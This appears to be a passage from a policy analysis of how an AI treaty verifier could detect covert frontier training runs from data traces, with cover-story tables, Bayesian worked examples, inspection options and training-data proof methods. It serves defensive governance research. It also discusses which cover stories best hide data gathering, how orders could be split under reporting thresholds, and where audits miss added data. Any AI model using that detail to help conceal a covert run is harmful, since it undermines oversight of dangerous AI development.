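A secret project could be run by an established AI developer with a full corpus, a state that can draw on a national search company, or a newcomer with chips and money but no data. These three roughly match the offenders Scher considers, except that his weakest group is academics and others with few resources.

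An established developer hiding a frontier project can reuse its old corpus, training environments and software for rewriting text, and can say that any continued crawling is for its chatbot. It would still have to order tasks harder than its declared models need, and it might generate far more text than its customers receive. Some of its staff would also know about the project. The verifier knows that the company exists and may already have inspectors on site to check its chips. She can also ask for internal records that a hidden organisation would never show her.

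The state project has as much web text as it wants. If the search company's index were as large as Google's, at over 100 petabytes, copying it over a 10-gigabit connection would take about two and a half years. It would be more practical to extract the text on the company's machines, but some of its engineers would then know about the job. The crawling would look normal because the search engine needs it anyway. The evidence abroad might be questions sent to foreign AI models and orders for expert work in fields where the country lacks specialists. To learn about anything else, the verifier would need an informant or an intelligence service.

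The newcomer can copy several trillion tokens from public archives without standing out. It must get nearly everything else from outsiders, including expert-written tasks, training environments and answers from stronger models. It also has to hire people who know how to use these materials. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, so somebody might notice a shipping company recruiting dozens of them.

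The newcomer would therefore leave the most traces and is also the least likely of the three to match the frontier. The established developer could start its training run soonest and would leave the fewest traces outside its own organization.

### Which traces each cover story explains

The table compares five cover stories with six traces. "Partly" means that the story explains the activity but not its scale or variety.

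| Trace | Search engine | Service running existing models | Scientific computing | Permitted narrow model | Digital library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy web crawling | Yes: an index needs billions of pages | Yes: chatbots look up pages for users | No: simulations need measurements, not web pages | Partly: one field needs far fewer pages | Partly: a web archive needs them, but a book library does not |
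| Buying books in bulk | Partly: book search needs the text, but publishers can supply files | No: answering users does not require scanning whole libraries | No: simulations do not use books | Partly: it needs textbooks in its field, but not novels | Yes: scanning books is its purpose |
| Ordering expert-written tasks in many fields | Partly: search companies pay people to grade results, not to write hard problems | Partly: product tests need some tasks, but not a constant supply | No: experts would check results, not write exam problems | Partly: it needs tasks in one field | No: a library has no model to test |
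| Sending another company's model millions of questions | Partly: a model can summarise pages, but that takes no reasoning exercises | Partly: comparing rival products takes thousands of questions | Partly: scientists use models to write code, but only for their own work | Partly: small models often learn from larger ones, but in one field | Partly: a model can catalogue books, but the questions would be about books |
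| Storing trillions of tokens of rewritten text | No: an index needs the original pages | No: the output should go to customers | No: simulations mostly produce numbers | Yes: small models can also train on trillions of tokens | No: a library keeps the originals |
| Deleting benchmark questions from text | No: people search for exam questions | No: a finished model has no training data to clean | No: there is no text to clean | Yes: its developer also needs honest test scores | No: a library has no reason to discard them |

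Scientific computing is the worst cover story for gathering data. It explains the chips but almost nothing else in the table, so it would suit only a project that already had everything it needed. Even then, the verifier could question the story without finding traces of data gathering. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's claimed work makes sense given its aims, and would be suspicious if a major AI company used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. They also suggest that owners could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, or agree on a way for the verifier to check it.

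The permitted narrow model is the only cover story that at least partly explains every trace, and it is also believable as a business plan. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that small models with the right data can match much larger ones. In their comparison of two models on a standard test of picking out objects in images, the one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and the one with 3 billion scored 73.4.

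However, a company that uses this story admits to training a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for all but very small runs, so the verifier could examine the data, the code and the result. She would also have to consider a company's approved models together, because several innocent-looking narrow models could be merged into a general one, as DeepSeek merged expert models to make V4.

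A large technology company may run a search engine, a chatbot and a narrow-model team, and also scan books. It could then truthfully explain most of the evidence in the table. The verifier could dispute only amounts, such as how many expert tasks the declared products could use.

### Combining two traces

Suppose the verifier starts from odds of 1 to 99 and finds two traces. One is heavy crawling, with the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example (60% of covert projects and 20% of innocent organisations). The other is an order for expert-written problems in several fields. Suppose 20% of covert projects and 2% of innocent organisations place one, which gives a ratio of 10. If the traces are independent, she multiplies both ratios:

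(1 ÷ 99) × 3 × 10 = 30 ÷ 99, or 30 chances in 129 ≈ 23%

Independence means that innocent organisations that place such orders are no more likely to crawl than other innocent organisations, and that the same holds among covert projects. This is doubtful, because most buyers of expert problems develop AI, and AI developers tend to crawl. In the extreme case, every organisation that places the order also crawls, whether or not it has a covert project. The crawling then adds nothing to the order:

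(1 ÷ 99) × 10 = 10 ÷ 99, or 10 chances in 109 ≈ 9%

The right answer often lies between these two, but it can be higher than 23%. Two traces that rarely occur together in innocent organisations are stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios suggests. For example, libraries buy books and hospitals may buy medical questions, but few innocent organisations do both.

The ratios also depend on the cover story. For a company that runs a chatbot, crawling had a ratio of about 1.1 in the earlier example, so it hardly matters. Multiplying that by 10 for the order gives a belief of about 10%. For an organisation that claims to do only scientific computing, crawling might have a ratio of 60, as it did for the defence ministry. The verifier's belief would then be 86% if the two traces are independent, or 38% if the order adds nothing to the crawling.

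She must also avoid counting one event twice. A bank's alert and a vendor's tip about the same payment are evidence of a single order.

### How many innocent organisations she would flag

Starting odds of 1 to 99 make sense for a short list of organisations with enough chips and expertise to attempt a frontier run, but would be far too high for everyone who buys data or crawls the web. The table shows the results of applying the same two traces to a short list and to a broad search. An organisation is flagged only if it shows both traces. The numbers flagged are averages, so they can be fractions.

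| Organisations she screens | How the traces are related | Covert projects flagged | Innocent organisations flagged | Chance that a flagged organisation is covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 1 is covert | Independent | 0.12 | 0.4 | 23% |
| 100, of which 1 is covert | Every buyer also crawls | 0.2 | 2 | 9% |
| 10,000, of which 2 are covert | Independent | 0.24 | 40 | 0.6% |
| 10,000, of which 2 are covert | Every buyer also crawls | 0.4 | 200 | 0.2% |

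In the broad search, she would have to investigate between 40 and 200 innocent organisations and would probably miss both covert projects. On the short list, she would flag at most a couple of innocent organisations, but a covert project would still have at least an 80% chance of escaping detection. Data traces are therefore more useful for checking organisations she already has some reason to watch than for finding unknown ones.

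The cost of a false alarm depends on what she does next. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings. It starts with a request for clarification, then moves to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a precautionary pause, in which the suspect turns off some or all of its AI chips. Turning off the 20,000 chips in the earlier example for a week would cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Doing this to 40 innocent organisations of that size would cost nearly $270 million, and governments would probably lose patience with the treaty well before the fortieth pause.

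Asking a buyer for clarification takes little effort and can be more informative than finding another trace. Suppose 90% of innocent buyers could document what they did with the expert problems, while only 30% of covert projects could produce a convincing account. An unconvincing answer would then be seven times as likely from a covert project as from an innocent buyer (70% versus 10%), which would raise a 9% suspicion to about 41%. A convincing answer would lower it to about 3%.

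The verifier also needs a rule for when to inspect. If failing to inspect a covert project does five times as much harm as inspecting an innocent organisation, she should inspect whenever the probability of a covert project exceeds one in six (about 17%). She would inspect at 23% but not at 9%, so her decision would depend on whether the traces were independent. The factor of five is invented, and governments that fear a catastrophe might choose a much larger one.

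### What the verifier could ask for

A treaty could start by requiring high-risk organisations to declare the size, origin and intended use of each of their datasets. The declarations would need a common format and a size threshold. Gupta and colleagues want standard documentation for datasets, including "Data Provenance Cards" that record where the parts of a mixed dataset came from. Scher and Thiergart say developers' own reports of test results give very little confidence by themselves, and a list of datasets would be no better unless someone checked it.

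Baker and colleagues suggest a way to check a developer's declaration of its training data. The verifier would pick random samples, and the developer would show where each one came from by pointing to its position in a public dataset, having the supplier confirm it, or handing over the program that generated it. The developer could also give the verifier a *hash* of each dataset, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. This would commit the developer to the declared data without revealing it. A hash couldn't expose a copy that the developer never declared, but a false declaration would give employees and vendors something specific to contradict.

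Inspectors could also review the data that goes into declared training runs. Software could check whether the mix of tokens fits the claimed type of data, or an AI model could read the data and look for anything unexpected. If a company declared a chemistry model, a corpus full of legal problems and software tasks would contradict its story. Inspectors would need complete logs of each run, a secure place to examine them, and a definition of a prohibited improvement in data, which Scher expects to be difficult to write.

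Restricting the spread of valuable data would hinder a newcomer but have little effect on an established developer that already owned the data. If developers guarded their training environments and vendors limited who could buy them, the newcomer would have to commission its own, which would create more witnesses. But Scher thinks such limits would only delay secret projects at first and would not provide continuing assurance that those projects had made no progress.

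Interviews would require a treaty that gives inspectors access to staff and protects those who talk. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement in which an employee reads the employer's declarations on a computer while representatives of both sides supervise from where they cannot see the screen. The employee can then say whether the declarations match the work. Every employee's visit would last equally long, to protect those who speak up. Interviews would help most with the established developer, whose staff the verifier can identify.

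*Challenge inspections*, which a treaty member can demand at short notice, could reach an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any facility in a member state, and that state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used them. One likely reason is that demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, so a 23% suspicion based on crawling and purchases might not persuade a government to demand one. Scher also suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Inspectors following a data trace should look for contracts, download logs and contractors' instructions rather than the disks that hold the corpus.

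Permanent inspectors could check a company without anyone having to accuse it first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk AI organisations. They could routinely compare data orders with declared products. He also suggests regularly testing declared models for unexplained gains in ability, which might expose a company that had used a secret model's output to improve its public one.

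### Proving what a model trained on

A company might say it bought 100,000 chemistry problems for a permitted model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a way to test claims like this. They call it *proof-of-training-data*, meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a particular model.

In their version, the developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. The main test works because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer claims that a batch of text came just before the tenth checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the batch unusually well. Choi and colleagues showed this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and found that sampling 1%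 of the data was enough to see the effect.

The new tests also prevent a developer from inventing a dataset to fit a finished model. A hash of the whole dataset determines the model's random starting point and the order of the training data, so changing a single bit would change both. If a stretch of training still looks suspicious, the verifier repeats it and compares the results. Without these repeats, the tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training.

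The method detected fake records that joined two separate training runs, and developers who had used less data than they claimed. It could miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, because that data does not exist before training begins. These gaps matter because much of the specialised data used in post-training falls within them.

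*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem of added data. Its software records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every training update, signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and repeats a random 1% of the updates. It detected added, removed and substituted data in amounts large enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. In the main tests, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

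The system was designed to expose dishonest research, and it has two weaknesses as a treaty tool. The largest model it was tested on had 2 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 800 times as many. The practical version also assumes that developers cannot break into a disguised program running on their own computers, which is risky to assume when the developer is a government.

Random repeats work well only against large deceptions. *SciCheck* (2026) calculates that if a developer has faked 10% of the segments of a training run, repeating 29 random segments exposes the fraud at least 95% of the time:

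1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

If a developer had tampered with only 1% of the segments, the same formula would require 299 repeats.

All these methods apply only to runs that the verifier knows about, and they can't show that the data wasn't also used elsewhere. The company could train its permitted model on the chemistry problems, prove that it did, and use the same problems in a secret run. A failed proof would expose the cover story, but a successful one would show only how the declared model was trained.

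### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

A company's choice of training data is one of its most valuable secrets, and Choi and colleagues' method requires showing it to the verifier along with the model and the code. If the inspectors worked for a rival country, verification could spread the data the treaty was trying to contain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

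The usual reply is to let a machine examine the data instead of a person. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a computer cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. The verifier first receives only hashes of the data and checkpoints. After confirming that the cluster cannot communicate with the outside world or store anything permanently, the developer loads the files. The cluster then runs the verifier's tests and reports the results. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides inspect, and think verifying rules on AI development in data centres could become possible within a few years of serious effort.

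Another possible solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this method to language models, letting an auditor check a claim about a model without seeing its parameters or repeating the computation. But *OVIG* (2026) finds that such systems require too much computation for routine large-scale training. Liu and Sharma cite one that needs just under a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro could take almost two days.

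A mathematically sound test can also fail because of the procedure around it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several published schemes for certifying models and found that most either assumed the developer's data or model could be trusted, or did not specify when the developer would learn which data the audit would use. A dishonest developer who knew the audit data in advance could prepare a model to pass. The remedy is to make the developer commit to its data and model before learning the audit data, for example by handing over hashes.

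Privacy is a problem even for people with no connection to AI development. Website logs record ordinary readers, bank records show unrelated payments, and a chatbot's stored conversations may contain medical questions. Baker and colleagues suggest storing usage data for only a few days when nothing looks wrong, keeping it in its owner's country, and limiting the output of automated checks to a yes or no. A treaty could also set high reporting thresholds for data traces, so that a bank would report a $20 million payment to a data vendor but not a student's purchase of a textbook. The thresholds would have to apply to the combined purchases of related buyers, or a project could split its orders to stay below them.

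Governments could also misuse these powers. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. A system for identifying anonymous book buyers and crawler operators could help a government find journalists, or people archiving pages that it wants to delete. Requiring a judge's approval would help where courts are independent. Baker and colleagues suggest having several parties approve any enforcement action. This would protect a foreign company better than a country's own dissidents, because the government could act against the dissidents alone.

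Scher's proposals include research on better lie detectors, because more reliable interviews would make it easier to trust officials' statements. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because of their potential for abuse.
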